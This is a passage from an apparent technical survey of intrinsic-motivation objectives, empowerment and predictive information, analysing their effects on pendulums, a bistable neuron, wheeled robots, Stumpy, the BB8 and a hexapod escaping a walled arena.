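In another experiment, the agent had to learn its model as it went. To encourage exploration, Jung and colleagues raised an action's empowerment score, up to the maximum possible value, when the agent was unsure of the outcome. The agent settled into good behaviour within 3 episodes, whereas a standard learning algorithm with an explicit goal took between 23 and 165, depending on how finely it divided the states. But they ran this experiment only on the pendulum, which returned to its starting position every 500 steps and could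 never fall for good. On the bicycle, the same scoring would make an unfamiliar lean look attractive until the agent learned what happens there, and it might have to fall to learn that.

Jung and colleagues report that they set the noise and the horizon by trial and error for each system, looking for the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect. They also note that all their tasks are about staying "alive", where the goal people would naturally choose is the state with the most options. Empowerment would not help someone who wanted to hold the pendulum at an oblique angle.

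Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, explain why the upright position does so well. If the agent's pushes are small, its empowerment (in natural units rather than bits) becomes

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln(1 + \rho_i\,\sigma_i).$$

Here $\rho_i$ measures how strongly the later state responds to one independent pattern of pushes, and $\sigma_i$ is how much of a fixed total power the agent puts into that pattern. Empowerment is therefore highest where a small push makes a large difference later. Gravity magnifies every push when the pendulum is near the top, but near the bottom it pulls the pendulum back and undoes much of the push.

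With this method, Tiomkin and colleagues swung up and balanced a single pendulum, a double pendulum and a pole on a cart. The single pendulum needed the strongest available torque for about 13 seconds to reach the top, then only very small torques to stay there. An agent may also not need equations for its world. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) estimated empowerment from recorded movements and used it as the only reward for a pole on a cart. The agent learned to swing the pole up about as well as agents rewarded specifically for doing so.

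### Predictive information as a bonus for swinging up

The best-known test of PI on a pole is an experiment that Zahedi and colleagues published in 2013. It differs from the 2008 experiment in almost every respect. The agent had to swing the pole up and then balance it in the middle of the track. It received a task reward only while the pole was within 5 degrees of vertical, and the reward was larger the closer the cart was to the centre. It also received a bonus, the one-step PI of the pole angles over each 20-second episode.

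They tried weights of 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the largest possible bonus was a twentieth of the largest possible task reward. For each setting they ran the learning process 100 times, updating the controller 10,000 times in each run. They tested four neural-network controllers and discuss in detail the one that showed the clearest differences.

All the nonzero weights sped up learning for roughly the first 4,000 updates. The agents without a bonus then overtook those with a 5 per cent bonus, and by about 5,000 updates they had matched or slightly passed those at 2.5 and 3.75 per cent. Only the 1.25 per cent group stayed ahead. Zahedi and colleagues did not find the differences significant and concluded that PI brought no significant benefit on this task. They also tried using the entropy of the pole angle as the bonus, which is the variety term of PI without the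 penalty for unpredictability. With this bonus, every weight improved both the speed of learning and the final result.

They chose this task partly because they expected PI to conflict with it. A balanced pole shows almost the same angle all the time, so both the entropy of its readings and their PI are low. The PI bonus therefore rewards the agent for doing something other than balancing. This can help early in learning, when the task reward is almost always zero and most changes to the controller don't affect it. The bonus for varied angles gets the pole moving until it happens to pass through the rewarded zone. Once the agent can balance the pole, the same bonus pulls it away from balancing.

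Maximizing entropy also conflicts with balancing, so that conflict can't explain why entropy did better than PI. Zahedi and colleagues speculate that PI's penalty for unpredictability didn't help because the simulated pole contains no randomness, so its motion is already regular. The penalty may only have weakened the push to explore. This explanation fits their finding that PI and entropy did about equally well in a separate experiment with a six-legged robot, whose sensor readings were harder to predict.

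In a later study of another six-legged robot, *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents*, Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2016) found a clearer benefit. They multiplied PI by the reward for walking instead of adding it. With the walking reward alone, the robot made no significant progress in more than half of the runs. The best results came from a mixture with a quarter of the weight on PI. Walking requires the legs to move in a varied and regular way, which also raises PI. This overlap may not fully explain the benefit, because the study also changed the learning method and how the rewards were combined. Montúfar and colleagues expect that many behaviours with maximal PI would do badly at any particular task.

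### What predictive information alone would do with a pole

Neither the 2008 nor the 2013 experiment shows whether a PI maximizer avoids dropping a pole. The 2008 experiment used only empowerment. In the 2013 experiment, PI was a small bonus on top of a task reward, and the agent could always raise a lowered pole again, so there was no trap to avoid. No published experiment appears to have used PI alone to control a pole, so the answers below are inferred from the definitions.

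Take the swing-up version first. A pole at rest has a PI of zero at every angle, because its reading never changes. It makes no difference to the score whether the pole hangs, leans or stands upright. To score well, the agent has to keep the pole moving through many angles in a regular pattern. Suppose the sensor divides the full circle into 36 bins, and a time step is as long as the pole needs to cross one bin. A steady rotation then gives $\log_2 36 \approx 5.2$ bits. A regular swing back and forth through 18 bins gives only about 3.2 bits, partly because it covers fewer angles and partly because the angle alone doesn't show which way the pole is moving. (A sensor for speed would remove most of that uncertainty.)

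The PI maximizer would therefore spin the pole if it could. Zahedi and colleagues did not permit rotation, so the best pattern would be a wide, regular swing. In both cases the pole passes through the upright position, and maximizing PI gives the agent no reason to stop it there.

In the 2008 model, a fallen pole shows the same angle forever, so its PI is zero, as in the silent room. An agent that maximizes long-run PI and knows the system would therefore keep the pole off the cart. A motionless upright pole also has zero PI, so instead of holding the pole still, the agent would swing it from side to side within the range from which it can still recover. The pole is briefly at rest at each end of a swing, so it has to turn back before 43 degrees. This range covers about 48 of the 101 bins. In the ideal case, with the pole crossing one bin per step, the swing would yield about 4.6 bits of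 PI.

Both agents would then avoid the trap, but with different safety margins. The empowerment maximizer keeps the pole near the vertical, as far as possible from the angles at which it could no longer be recovered. The PI maximizer scores higher with a wider swing, so it has a reason to approach those angles repeatedly. An unexpected gust at the end of a swing could knock its pole down.

Long-run PI would give an agent that knew about such gusts a reason to swing less widely only if some way of swinging were completely safe. If the noise has no upper limit, as with Gaussian noise, the pole eventually falls under every policy, so long-run PI is zero for careful and careless agents alike. To distinguish them, a designer would have to measure PI over episodes of limited length, in which an early fall lowers the score by leaving a long, unchanging record. Empowerment does not have this problem,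 because it is calculated over a fixed number of future steps.

Maximizing PI with little look-ahead would give an agent even less reason to keep the pole upright. While the pole is falling, its angle keeps changing and each reading helps predict the next, so a learner that compares neighbouring readings gets a good score. The score drops only after the pole has landed.

Maximizing time-local PI (TiPI) could work directly against balancing the pole. In a simple loop that multiplies each small deviation by a factor $L$ and adds noise of constant size, TiPI with a two-step window is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+L^2)$ bits, which grows as $L$ moves away from zero in either direction. A pole stays balanced only if deviations shrink, which requires $L$ to be between $-1$ and $1$. A learner that keeps raising TiPI would therefore tend to undercorrect or overcorrect leans until the pole fell.

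The nearest experimental evidence comes from a different drive, which rewards an agent for the variety of its future actions and states. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), such an agent constantly swings the pole "as if it were dancing", while an agent rewarded for staying alive holds it near vertical. A direct test of PI would be easy to set up, since Biehl and colleagues define both PI and empowerment as rules for choosing actions in one framework. The test would need some randomness in the pole's motion or some uncertainty about its state, because otherwise every plan has a PI of zero.

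### Keeping options and using them

The empowerment maximizer holds the pole still in a position from which it could send it in many directions, just as the agent in the four-state room waited next to the door. The PI maximizer, by contrast, has to keep the pole moving.

The actions used to calculate a state's empowerment can therefore be quite different from the ones the agent takes there. For an upright pole, the action distribution that achieves the maximum in the empowerment formula includes hard pushes to both sides, while the policy may consist of tiny corrections. Zhao and colleagues point out that the maximizing distribution is used only to measure empowerment.

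Unused options are valuable if a task may come later. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of someone who wants the pole to drop to the right. This is easy if the pole is upright, but a fallen pole can't be made upright again. A state with high empowerment is therefore a good place to wait for an unknown task, though if no task ever comes, the agent will keep balancing the pole forever.

The PI maximizer uses only the options it can use repeatedly. In the 2008 model, it can drop the pole only once. The fall adds one sweep of readings to an endless record, and the readings then stop changing, so both long-run PI and empowerment drop to zero. Someone who wanted the pole to lie on the right would have to override either drive.

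## A single neuron with two stable states

Martius and colleagues worked out how a drive for predictive information (PI) affects a system much simpler than a pole on a cart: a single artificial neuron that drives one motor and receives one sensor reading. The neuron can get stuck in either of two states, and the rule that raises its PI gets it out of both without any look-ahead.

### Feedback, bias and the two wells

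At each step, the sensor reading is

$$s_t = \tanh(C s_{t-1} + h) + \xi_t.$$

The neuron multiplies its latest reading by $C$, adds $h$ and passes the sum through the function tanh to get the action $a$, which lies between −1 and 1. The next reading equals the action plus a little random noise, $\xi_t$. For example, the action could be the speed a controller requests from a wheel, and the reading could be the speed the wheel reaches.

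The feedback strength $C$ sets how strongly each reading influences the next. The bias $h$ pushes each reading up or down regardless of the previous one.

Suppose $h = 0$ and there is no noise. If $C$ is below 1, every reading is closer to zero than the one before, so the neuron settles at zero. If $C$ is above 1, zero is an unstable equilibrium, and small readings grow until the flattening of tanh stops them at one of two stable values. These are ±0.50 for $C = 1.1$, ±0.66 for $C = 1.2$ and ±0.96 for $C = 2$.

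The neuron then behaves like a ball rolling slowly through a landscape with two valleys, or wells. The ball's position is the neuron's total input, $z = Cs + h$, and the height of the ground is

$$U(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 - hz - C\ln\cosh z.$$

At every step, the ball moves downhill by an amount equal to the slope, and noise jolts it. Raising $C$ deepens the wells, and the ridge between them is about six times as high at $C = 1.5$ as at $C = 1.2$. Changing $h$ tilts the landscape, making one well shallower and the other deeper.

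Each well is a trap, but the neuron can escape when a run of noise carries the ball over the ridge. The average wait grows exponentially with the height of the ridge and rises steeply as the noise gets weaker. At $C = 1.2$, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, a standard approximation gives an average wait of somewhat more than 1,000 steps. Halving the standard deviation raises the wait to more than 100 million steps.

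The neuron's settings create these wells. There is no obstacle between them in the world, since the action directly sets the next reading in either well. Empowerment doesn't depend on the controller, so it has the same value in both wells and on the ridge, and an empowerment maximizer would have no reason to prefer any of these states.

### The long-run drive

Suppose the neuron keeps $h$ at 0 and sets $C$ to maximize one-step PI over an endless run. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, PI is only about 0.2 bits at $C = 0.5$, because disturbances fade quickly and each reading gives little information about the next. As $C$ approaches 1, disturbances last longer and the readings spread out, which raises PI to about 1.5 bits at $C = 1$. PI peaks at about 1.9 bits near $C = 1.1$, where the readings cover both wells and the region between them. It falls to about 1.1 bits at $C = 1.5$, because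 the neuron stays close to one of two values.

Earlier studies that Martius and colleagues summarize also found that maximizing long-run PI moves $C$ to a value slightly above 1, which they call the effective bifurcation point. A bifurcation is a change in the number or type of a system's stable states, and in the noiseless neuron it happens at exactly $C = 1$. At the effective bifurcation point, the neuron has two stable states, but noise can still switch it between them, so maximizing long-run PI keeps the traps shallow enough to leave.

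For large $C$, almost all the remaining PI is the 1 bit that identifies which well the neuron is in. This bit counts toward the PI measured in a single run only if the neuron visits both wells. At $C = 2$ the average wait for a switch is many trillions of steps, so in any realistic run the neuron would stay in one well and the measured PI would be about 0.02 bits. The silent rooms example has the same gap between one run and many runs.

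PI doesn't always peak near such a transition. In *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, Chen and Prokopenko (2024) simulated a magnet as a 50-by-50 grid of sites that each point up or down. They treated each site as an agent that senses how well it agrees with its four neighbours and either flips or stays put. When the coupling between neighbours is strong, the sites lock together and PI falls to nearly zero. With one common rule for flipping, PI peaks close to the critical coupling, where the grid as a whole begins to align. With another rule, PI peaks at the weakest coupling, because a site then flips on almost every turn and its next reading is the reverse of the last.

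Empowerment was highest under both rules when the grid had locked. A site whose neighbours all point the same way can always sense whether it has flipped, so it has 1 bit of empowerment, while a site with two neighbours pointing each way senses no difference and has 0 bits. Maximizing PI therefore kept the sites out of the locked state that maximizing empowerment favoured. But unlike the silent room, this state is not a trap, because a locked site could still flip and sense the result.

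### What a two-step window rewards

The formula for time-local PI (TiPI) with a two-step window already suggested that the drive would work against balancing a pole. It takes only a few lines to derive.

The window starts from a known reading $s_{t-2}$, which would determine the next two readings exactly if there were no noise. Noise shifts the first of them by $\xi_{t-1}$. The loop multiplies this shift by a factor $L$, the system's sensitivity to small disturbances, and new noise $\xi_t$ is added, so the second reading is off by $L\xi_{t-1} + \xi_t$.

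If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the second reading has variance $(1+L^2)\sigma^2$. For someone who knows the first reading, only the new noise is uncertain, so the variance is $\sigma^2$. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, which gives

$$\text{TiPI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big((1+L^2)\sigma^2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+L^2).$$

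The amount of noise cancels out. The natural logarithm gives a result in nats, and dividing by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ converts it to bits. A sensitivity of 0 gives 0 bits, 1 gives 0.5 bits and 2 gives 1.16 bits.

For the neuron, the sensitivity is $L = C(1 - a^2)$. It equals $C$ when the action is zero and approaches 0 as the action nears 1 or −1, where tanh is almost flat. The curvature of the landscape $U$ is exactly $1 - L$, so $L$ is near 0 at the bottom of a steep well, 1 on flat ground, and above 1 on the ridge. Raising TiPI therefore flattens the ground under the ball and, if it continues, turns that ground into a ridge.

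Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Information Anatomy of Stochastic Equilibria*, checked this theory independently and objected that the general formula Martius and colleagues use depends on the actual readings inside the window, while their definition of TiPI fixes only the reading at the window's start. The robots were therefore not maximizing exactly TiPI as defined.

For a two-step window this hardly changes the result. Marzen and Crutchfield derived their own expression for a particle that moves noisily downhill, and maximizing it likewise reshapes the landscape so that the particle moves into unstable regions. Maximizing a version averaged over all the window's starting points flattens the whole landscape instead of acting only where the particle is. The push against the agent's current state therefore comes from starting the window at that state.

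### How the neuron leaves a well

To climb TiPI, the neuron changes $C$ and $h$ slightly at every step in the direction that raises the score:

$$\Delta C = \varepsilon\gamma\left(\frac{1}{2C} - s\,a\right), \qquad \Delta h = -\varepsilon\gamma\,a, \qquad \gamma = \frac{2L^2}{1+L^2}.$$

Here $s$ is the reading that enters the neuron, $a$ is the action that results, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the changes.

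The rule for $C$ has two opposing terms. The term $1/(2C)$ strengthens the feedback, and the product $s\,a$ weakens it once the neuron is in a well, where the reading and the action have the same sign. If $h$ stays at 0, the two terms balance at about $C = 1.19$. In the simulation by Martius and colleagues, which changed both $C$ and $h$, $C$ rose until it oscillated around 1.2. The response of a purely linear neuron doesn't flatten, so nothing would weaken the feedback and $C$ would keep growing until the readings diverged.

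The rule for $h$ always pushes against the current action. If the neuron is in the right-hand well, its action is positive, so $h$ falls and the landscape tilts to the left. The table shows this process for $C = 1.2$, assuming that $h$ changes slowly and noise is negligible.

| Stage | Bias $h$ | Reading $s$ | Sensitivity $L$ | TiPI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the right-hand well, no tilt | 0 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
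| The well becomes shallower | −0.040 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| The well is about to disappear | −0.056 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| In the left-hand well after the jump | −0.056 | −0.73 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

As the landscape tilts, the bottom of the right-hand well moves toward the ridge and becomes flatter. At a bias of about −0.056, the bottom and the ridge meet and the well disappears. The ball then rolls into the left-hand well. On the way it crosses the region where $L$ reaches 1.2, so TiPI briefly rises to 0.64 bits before it drops.

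The action is now negative, so the same rule raises $h$. The landscape tilts back to level and then to the right. At a bias of about +0.056, the left-hand well disappears and the neuron returns to where it started. Between these two bias values, both wells exist, and the neuron's history determines which one it is in. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis, and Martius and colleagues call the endless cycle a self-induced hysteresis oscillation.

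This escape does not depend on noise. The size of the noise cancels out of the update rules, so the cycle continues even in a completely deterministic neuron, which could never escape by chance. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $C$ fixed at 1.2, the neuron leaves its well after about 200 steps.

Martius and colleagues prefer not to call this learning, because the parameters never settle on final values. The rules match those of an older principle, homeokinesis, except for the factor $\gamma$, which affects only the speed. Der and Martius (2016), in *Dynamical self-consistency leads to behavioral development and emergent social interactions in robots*, describe homeokinesis as a balance between high predictability and high sensitivity.

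### Why the length of the window matters

Maximizing PI over a long run affects the bias differently from maximizing it over a short window. Over a run long enough for many switches, the neuron spends time in both wells, and PI is highest when they are equally deep. A learner that measures PI over such runs therefore moves the bias $h$ to 0 and keeps it there. In a short window, the neuron almost always stays in one well. PI then depends only on the shape of that well, and increasing it requires making the well shallower.

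The average time to switch wells separates the two cases. A window doesn't have to be only two steps long to produce the oscillation. If the neuron stays near the bottom of a well, so that $L$ hardly changes, TiPI in a window of $\tau$ steps is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + L^2 + L^4 + \dots + L^{2(\tau-1)}\right).$$

This also increases with $L$, so every window much shorter than the switching time pushes the neuron out of its well. At $C = 1.2$ and noise of 0.1, the switching time is much longer than ten steps but shorter than a million. With half the noise, it is much longer than a million steps.

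Martius and colleagues point out that switching times can be orders of magnitude longer than the robot's behaviour lasts. A long-run average would then include variety that the robot will never show. The robot could stay in one well with its bias at the supposedly best value, and maximizing the average would not change anything. The short window avoids this because it measures how the robot is moving now.

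A short window thus helps with a trap that the agent can leave, because a present lack of variety immediately affects the score. The long-run average helped with the one-way door to the silent room.

### Escape without foresight

The update rules use only the latest readings and the sensitivity at the present state. They destabilize whatever state the neuron is in, but contain no information about where it will go next. The neuron moves to the other stable state because its dynamics carry it there once the current state becomes unstable.

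Suppose we change the world so that the motor disconnects permanently when a reading falls below −0.3, after which the sensor shows the same value forever. The neuron starts in the right-hand well with $C = 1.2$ and noise of standard deviation 0.05. With fixed parameters, it would stay there for more than 100 million steps on average. If it instead adjusts its parameters by gradient ascent on TiPI with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it tilts the landscape and disconnects its motor after about 200 steps. TiPI rises until shortly before the reading reaches the threshold.

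Once the motor has disconnected, the rule can't undo the mistake. The reason is visible in the more general model that Martius and colleagues use for robots. For one sensor and one motor, it predicts each reading as $Va + Ts + b$, where $V$ is the effect of the action, $T$ is the effect of the previous reading apart from the action, and $b$ is a constant. The sensitivity is then

$$L = V(1 - a^2)C + T.$$

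The controller affects $L$ only through the term that contains $V$. If actions no longer affect the sensor, $V$ is zero and $L$ equals $T$ whatever the controller does. The gradient of TiPI with respect to $C$ and $h$ is then zero, so both stop changing. A robot has to estimate $V$ from its prediction errors, so its parameters may drift for a while until the estimate reaches zero. The same happens in the silent room, the noise room and the cycle room, since actions have no effect there.

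The push also becomes very weak in a deep well, even though the neuron's actions still work. At $C = 3$ the neuron's action is nearly 1, where tanh is almost flat, so $L$ is only about 0.03 and $\gamma$ is more than 300 times smaller than at $C = 1.2$. If $C$ stayed at 3, the bias would also have to move about 23 times as far before the well disappeared. The rule helps by gradually lowering $C$, but the start is extremely slow. Escape by destabilization therefore works best in traps where the agent still responds noticeably to small disturbances. A neuron would normally be in such a deep well only if it began there, since the rule keeps $C$ near 1.2.

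The drive has the same effect whether or not the state is a bad one. In the motor example, the right-hand well was the safe place, and the drive treated it exactly as it would treat a trap. The same was true of the balanced pole, and it also applies to a robot that needs to stand still or keep its distance from an edge.

Martius and colleagues vary a robot's actions without a random number generator, so all the variation has to come from how the robot is already moving. They found that this produces plenty of variety in active movement, but they caution that the method may explore too narrowly when the behaviour stabilizes the robot. They use the oscillating bias in robots with many joints, where it helps to coordinate movement.

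An objective based on information can still lead to stable postures. Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, reward an agent for producing information in a way that it can control. With no other reward, their simulated humanoid learned to right itself and stay upright.

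## Which behaviour scores highest in robots that move freely

A wheel whose controller reads only that wheel's speed works much like the single neuron. A robot with two such wheels can also travel, turn and run into walls, so maximizing predictive information (PI) could produce a wider range of behaviours. What the robot does in an arena without traps, such as pits or one-way doors, shows which behaviour maximizing PI favours when there is nothing to escape from.

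### Enough feedback to drive, little enough to let go

An early experiment, from 2008, measured the PI of a two-wheeled robot's sensor readings in a rectangular arena with several obstacles. PI was highest when the robot both explored the arena and responded to its surroundings. Zahedi and colleagues built on this experiment in their 2009 work.

The neuron's formula suggests why PI would peak there. Let each wheel's requested speed be $a = \tanh(Cs)$, where $s$ is the measured speed and $C$ is the feedback strength. On open floor, the wheel reaches the requested speed. Suppose, for illustration, that a wall cuts the measured speed to half the requested speed. Without noise, a wheel that starts out moving settles at the following values, where 1 is full speed.

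| Feedback strength $C$ | Requested speed on open floor | Requested speed against a wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

With weak feedback, the robot stops wherever it is. With strong feedback, it drives fast but keeps pushing when it hits a wall, because even the halved reading is enough to sustain the requested speed. At $C = 1.2$, it drives at two thirds of full speed, and after a collision the requested speed falls below a tenth of full speed within four steps. A small disturbance can then start the wheel turning the other way.

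A parked robot and a robot pressed against a wall both have nearly constant sensor readings, so PI is low at either extreme. The useful range is slightly above $C = 1$, near the effective bifurcation point where long-run PI also peaked for the neuron.

The robot can move away from a wall without foresight because touching the wall changes the wheel's reading. A hazard that left the wheels turning normally would not change the reading.

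### Two wheels that nearly reach the maximum

Zahedi and colleagues let their robots learn a policy from scratch. Their simulated robot was 10 cm across and drove in an empty, walled arena of 8 by 8 metres. Its only sensors measured how fast each wheel was turning, and its only actions set a target speed for each wheel. The researchers sorted both measured and target speeds into four bins: fast backward, slow backward, slow forward and fast forward. The controller acted ten times a second for a million steps, or more than 27 simulated hours.

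In one version, each wheel had its own controller, which could read only that wheel's speed. There were four possible readings, so the controller's PI could be at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. It reached 1.80 bits, or 90 per cent of the maximum (the paper's table gives 92 per cent).

The wheel got this score by flipping between two neighbouring speeds. After a fast backward reading, the controller requested any speed except fast backward. The wheel has too much inertia to change speed much in a tenth of a second, so the next reading was slow backward whichever speed the controller requested. After a slow backward reading, the controller requested fast backward 95 per cent of the time, and the cycle repeated. The other 5 per cent of the time, the wheel changed direction and then flipped between the two forward speeds in the same way.

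A simplified version of this pattern, with four states and a 5 per cent chance of reversing after each slow reading, gives nearly the same score. All four readings are about equally common, so the variety is almost exactly 2 bits. The next reading is certain after a fast one, but the chance of reversing adds about 0.29 bits of uncertainty after a slow one. Slow readings make up 51 per cent of the total, so the average uncertainty is 0.15 bits, which leaves a PI of 1.85 bits.

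A wheel that never reversed would show only two readings and score 1 bit. Reversing therefore adds almost a whole bit of variety and subtracts 0.15 bits. Rarer reversals would subtract even less, and a 1 per cent chance would raise PI to 1.96 bits. In the limit, the best wheel reverses extremely rarely, but it must still reverse sometimes. The one-way door to the silent room caused a similar jump in the opposite direction. Here the rare event does no harm because a wheel can always reverse again.

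PI thus favours long stretches in one direction. In the simplified pattern, each wheel reverses about once every four seconds. The robot drives straight when both wheels turn the same way and rotates on the spot when they turn in opposite directions.

In another version, one controller read and drove both wheels. It could in principle do everything that two separate controllers could, but its PI reached only 1.66 bits out of a maximum of 4. Different learning rates didn't solve the problem. Zahedi and colleagues then built a joint controller from the two separate policies that had already learned to score well. Its PI was twice that of a single wheel, and a million further updates hardly changed its policy.

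The first joint controller had evidently reached a local optimum, a policy that no small change could improve. So even in a world without traps, a learner can get stuck well short of the highest-scoring behaviour.

### Covering the arena as a by-product

To measure exploration, Zahedi and colleagues divided the arena into 400 square patches and counted the robot's visits to each. They tested single robots and chains of three and five robots, with either joint or separate wheel controllers. All six configurations eventually covered the whole arena.

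How quickly they did so didn't follow their PI. The chain of five with separate wheel controllers was the fastest, although its PI averaged only 0.84 bits, less than half that of the single robot with separate controllers. The single robot took much longer. (The chained robots had learned to coordinate their movements without communicating, which gave them longer runs across the floor.)

Covering the arena was a by-product, because the robot did not sense its position and PI therefore couldn't reward it for going anywhere. The robot would score the same if it were lifted off the floor and its wheels kept turning in the same pattern. If the two wheels always turned in opposite directions and reversed together, each wheel would also score as much as before, but the robot would only spin in place. In the simulation, the wheels had separate controllers, so they often turned the same way, and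 the robot then travelled across the flat floor.

Zahedi and colleagues warn that an experimenter cannot tell from a rise in average PI alone how a robot's behaviour has changed. The experimenter also has to watch the robot in its surroundings, because the robot's body determines what a change in PI means for its behaviour.

If the robot could sense which of the 400 patches it was on, the result would be different, because an agent that maximized long-run PI would have a direct reason to cover the arena. The maximum PI for that sensor is $\log_2 400 \approx 8.6$ bits, and the robot could approach it only by spending about equal time on every patch. At ten steps a second, it would usually still be on the same patch at the next step, so its readings would be easy to predict even if it wandered slowly and irregularly.

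Empowerment depends on the sensors too, as with the pole on a cart. If an agent that sensed only its wheel speeds were moved from the middle of an 8-metre arena to the middle of a 2-metre pen, it would lose most of its space to move, but its short-horizon empowerment would barely change because its wheels respond equally well in both.

Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn (2019), in *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, expect the choice of sensors to determine much of the behaviour of a real robot, the Sphero BB8, a ball with a small two-wheeled vehicle inside. If the robot sensed only how fast it was turning, it would change its heading and never roll anywhere, because turning is enough to vary that reading. In their later study, Scheunemann and colleagues add that if it also had an accelerometer, it would explore how spinning and rolling combine.

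PI does not specify a task, but a designer who wants a robot to travel can largely achieve this by giving it sensors that respond to travel. The designer could also unknowingly leave out the one sensor that would detect a loss of options.

### Stumpy, a real robot with noisy sensors

The 2009 simulation added no noise to the robot's sensors or motors, so its sensor readings were easier to predict than a real robot's. The update rules for time-local PI (TiPI) assume that prediction errors are small and Gaussian. Scheunemann and colleagues point out that a sensor whose readings drop suddenly breaks this assumption, and they recommend choosing other sensors or smoothing the readings.

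In *Self-exploration of the stumpy robot with predictive information maximization*, Martius, Jahn and colleagues (2014) ran the first test of their PI algorithm on a real robot. Stumpy stands on springy feet and uses two joints to swing its upper body, which lets it rock, hop or walk. Its sensor readings were very noisy, with sharp peaks, but it still developed a range of movements. It travelled in straight lines and curves, turned on the spot, moved fast with small swings, and rocked slowly from side to side with large ones.

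The researchers also put Stumpy in a wok, which they weighted to make it steadier. The robot began to rock slightly on its own, and the controller amplified the motion until the robot was revolving. When someone stopped the robot by hand, the controller started the rotation again. The theory of TiPI predicts this behaviour, and it occurred despite the noise.

But Stumpy could also fall over, which made its surroundings riskier than the simulated arena. Martius and colleagues report in the notes to their videos that in one session it tipped over and later fell a lot. Lying on its side was a trap for the robot. When it fell in the wok, it went on revolving only after someone had lifted it up.

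After one fall, the researchers held Stumpy in the air to show that it doesn't move without feedback from its surroundings, at least until it has adapted to the new situation. The single neuron had the same weakness once its motor was disconnected.

While swinging widely, Stumpy seemed to avoid a fall by bringing its upper body back to the centre shortly before it would have tipped over. A controller that only reacts to its current readings could do this without predicting a fall, if the lean changed a reading and the new reading reversed the motor. A wheel that stops pushing against a wall does much the same. Stumpy also fell often in another session, which counts against the idea that the drive was keeping it upright.

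### An arena without an edge and a table with one

The robot could drive back from anywhere in the simulated arena, so it would have kept all its options even if it had chosen its wheel speeds at random. Its wide coverage shows that maximizing predictive information doesn't leave this robot sitting in a corner, but it isn't evidence that the robot would avoid a place it couldn't return from.

The 2019 study of the BB8 came closer to testing avoidance, although its subject was how people perceive robots. Scheunemann and colleagues let the robot roll on a 180 by 120 cm surface with walls on three sides. They asked each of 16 participants to stand at the open side and keep the robot from rolling off. In one condition, the robot kept adapting by maximizing TiPI. In the other, it used a fixed network that the same method had trained beforehand.

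The adapting robot, which was still maximizing TiPI, tended to drive straight and turn when it met an obstacle. The robot with the fixed network mostly circled and rarely approached the open edge, so participants found it easier to keep on the table. The adapting robot was therefore more likely to fall. This difference came from the shape of their paths, because the robot could not sense the edge. Scheunemann and colleagues had hoped that people would think the adapting robot was approaching them, but participants judged it to be "suicidal".

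A sensor for the distance to the edge might not have made the robot more careful. TiPI rewards movements that amplify small changes in the sensor readings, so driving up to the edge and back could score well.

Falling off the table might not lower even long-run PI. If the robot survived the drop, it couldn't get back up, but it would have the whole floor to roll on, and its motion sensor readings could vary as much there as on the table. The fall would lower its score only if it damaged the robot or if the robot had a sensor for something it could do only on the table.

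In their next study, Scheunemann and colleagues used the BB8 again, but on a new table. They surrounded the table with a foam wall 2.5 cm high so that the robot could not fall off, even at very high speed.

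## Robots that start inside a pit or behind a wall

Scheunemann and colleagues let the BB8 roll around a circular table 91 cm across for about five minutes at a time, while participants nudged it with a wand. A foam wall kept the robot safe but left it no way out, so the study could not test escape.

Two studies from 2013 put simulated robots behind low walls or in a pit. In one, the experimenters rewarded a robot for getting out and added predictive information (PI) as a bonus. In the other, the robots maximized time-local PI (TiPI) and had no other reward.

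### Climbing out of a walled arena

The hardest task in the study by Zahedi and colleagues was "self-rescue", in which a six-legged robot, or hexapod, started in the centre of a closed rectangular arena and had to get out. The walls were 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m high. The lower part of each leg was 0.45 m long, so even the highest wall reached less than halfway to the robot's knees.

Motors drove two joints at each hip, 12 in all. The knees, ankles and whiskers had another 16 joints with springs but no motors. The controller was a single layer of 12 neurons, with nothing about legs or walking built in. Each neuron received all 12 hip angles and set the target for one of them. The controller therefore had 144 connection strengths and 12 biases, or 156 parameters.

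Each attempt lasted 25 seconds. If the robot was outside the arena at the end, its reward was its distance from the arena, and otherwise zero. This reward was extrinsic because it depended on the robot's position, which none of its sensors measured.

The bonus used only the hip angles. The computation needed for PI grows exponentially with the number of sensors, so Zahedi and colleagues computed one-step PI for pairs of joints rather than for all 12 at once. They picked 20 of the 66 possible pairs at random and added up the results.

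The learning procedure was the same as for the pole on a cart, with one comparison of two controllers per batch. The experiments used bonus weights of 0, 0.05, 1, 5 and 25 per cent, with 30 runs per setting. An escape counted as reliable when the robot ended 5 m beyond the walls. The table shows how many batches the robots needed to learn the task.

| Wall height | Batches without a bonus | Batches with PI at 1 per cent | Speed-up |
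|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 500 | 250 | 2 times |
| 0.1 m | 1,100 | 350 | about 3 times |
| 0.2 m | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5 times |

With two 25-second attempts per batch, learning to clear the highest wall took about 69 simulated hours without the bonus and 14 hours with it.

### Why the bonus speeds up the search

The bonus helped for the same reason as it did early in learning with the pole. Until some controller gets the robot out, both controllers in every pair earn zero from the task, so only the bonus can guide changes to the controller. It favours controllers that move the legs more, which are more likely to get the robot over the wall by accident.

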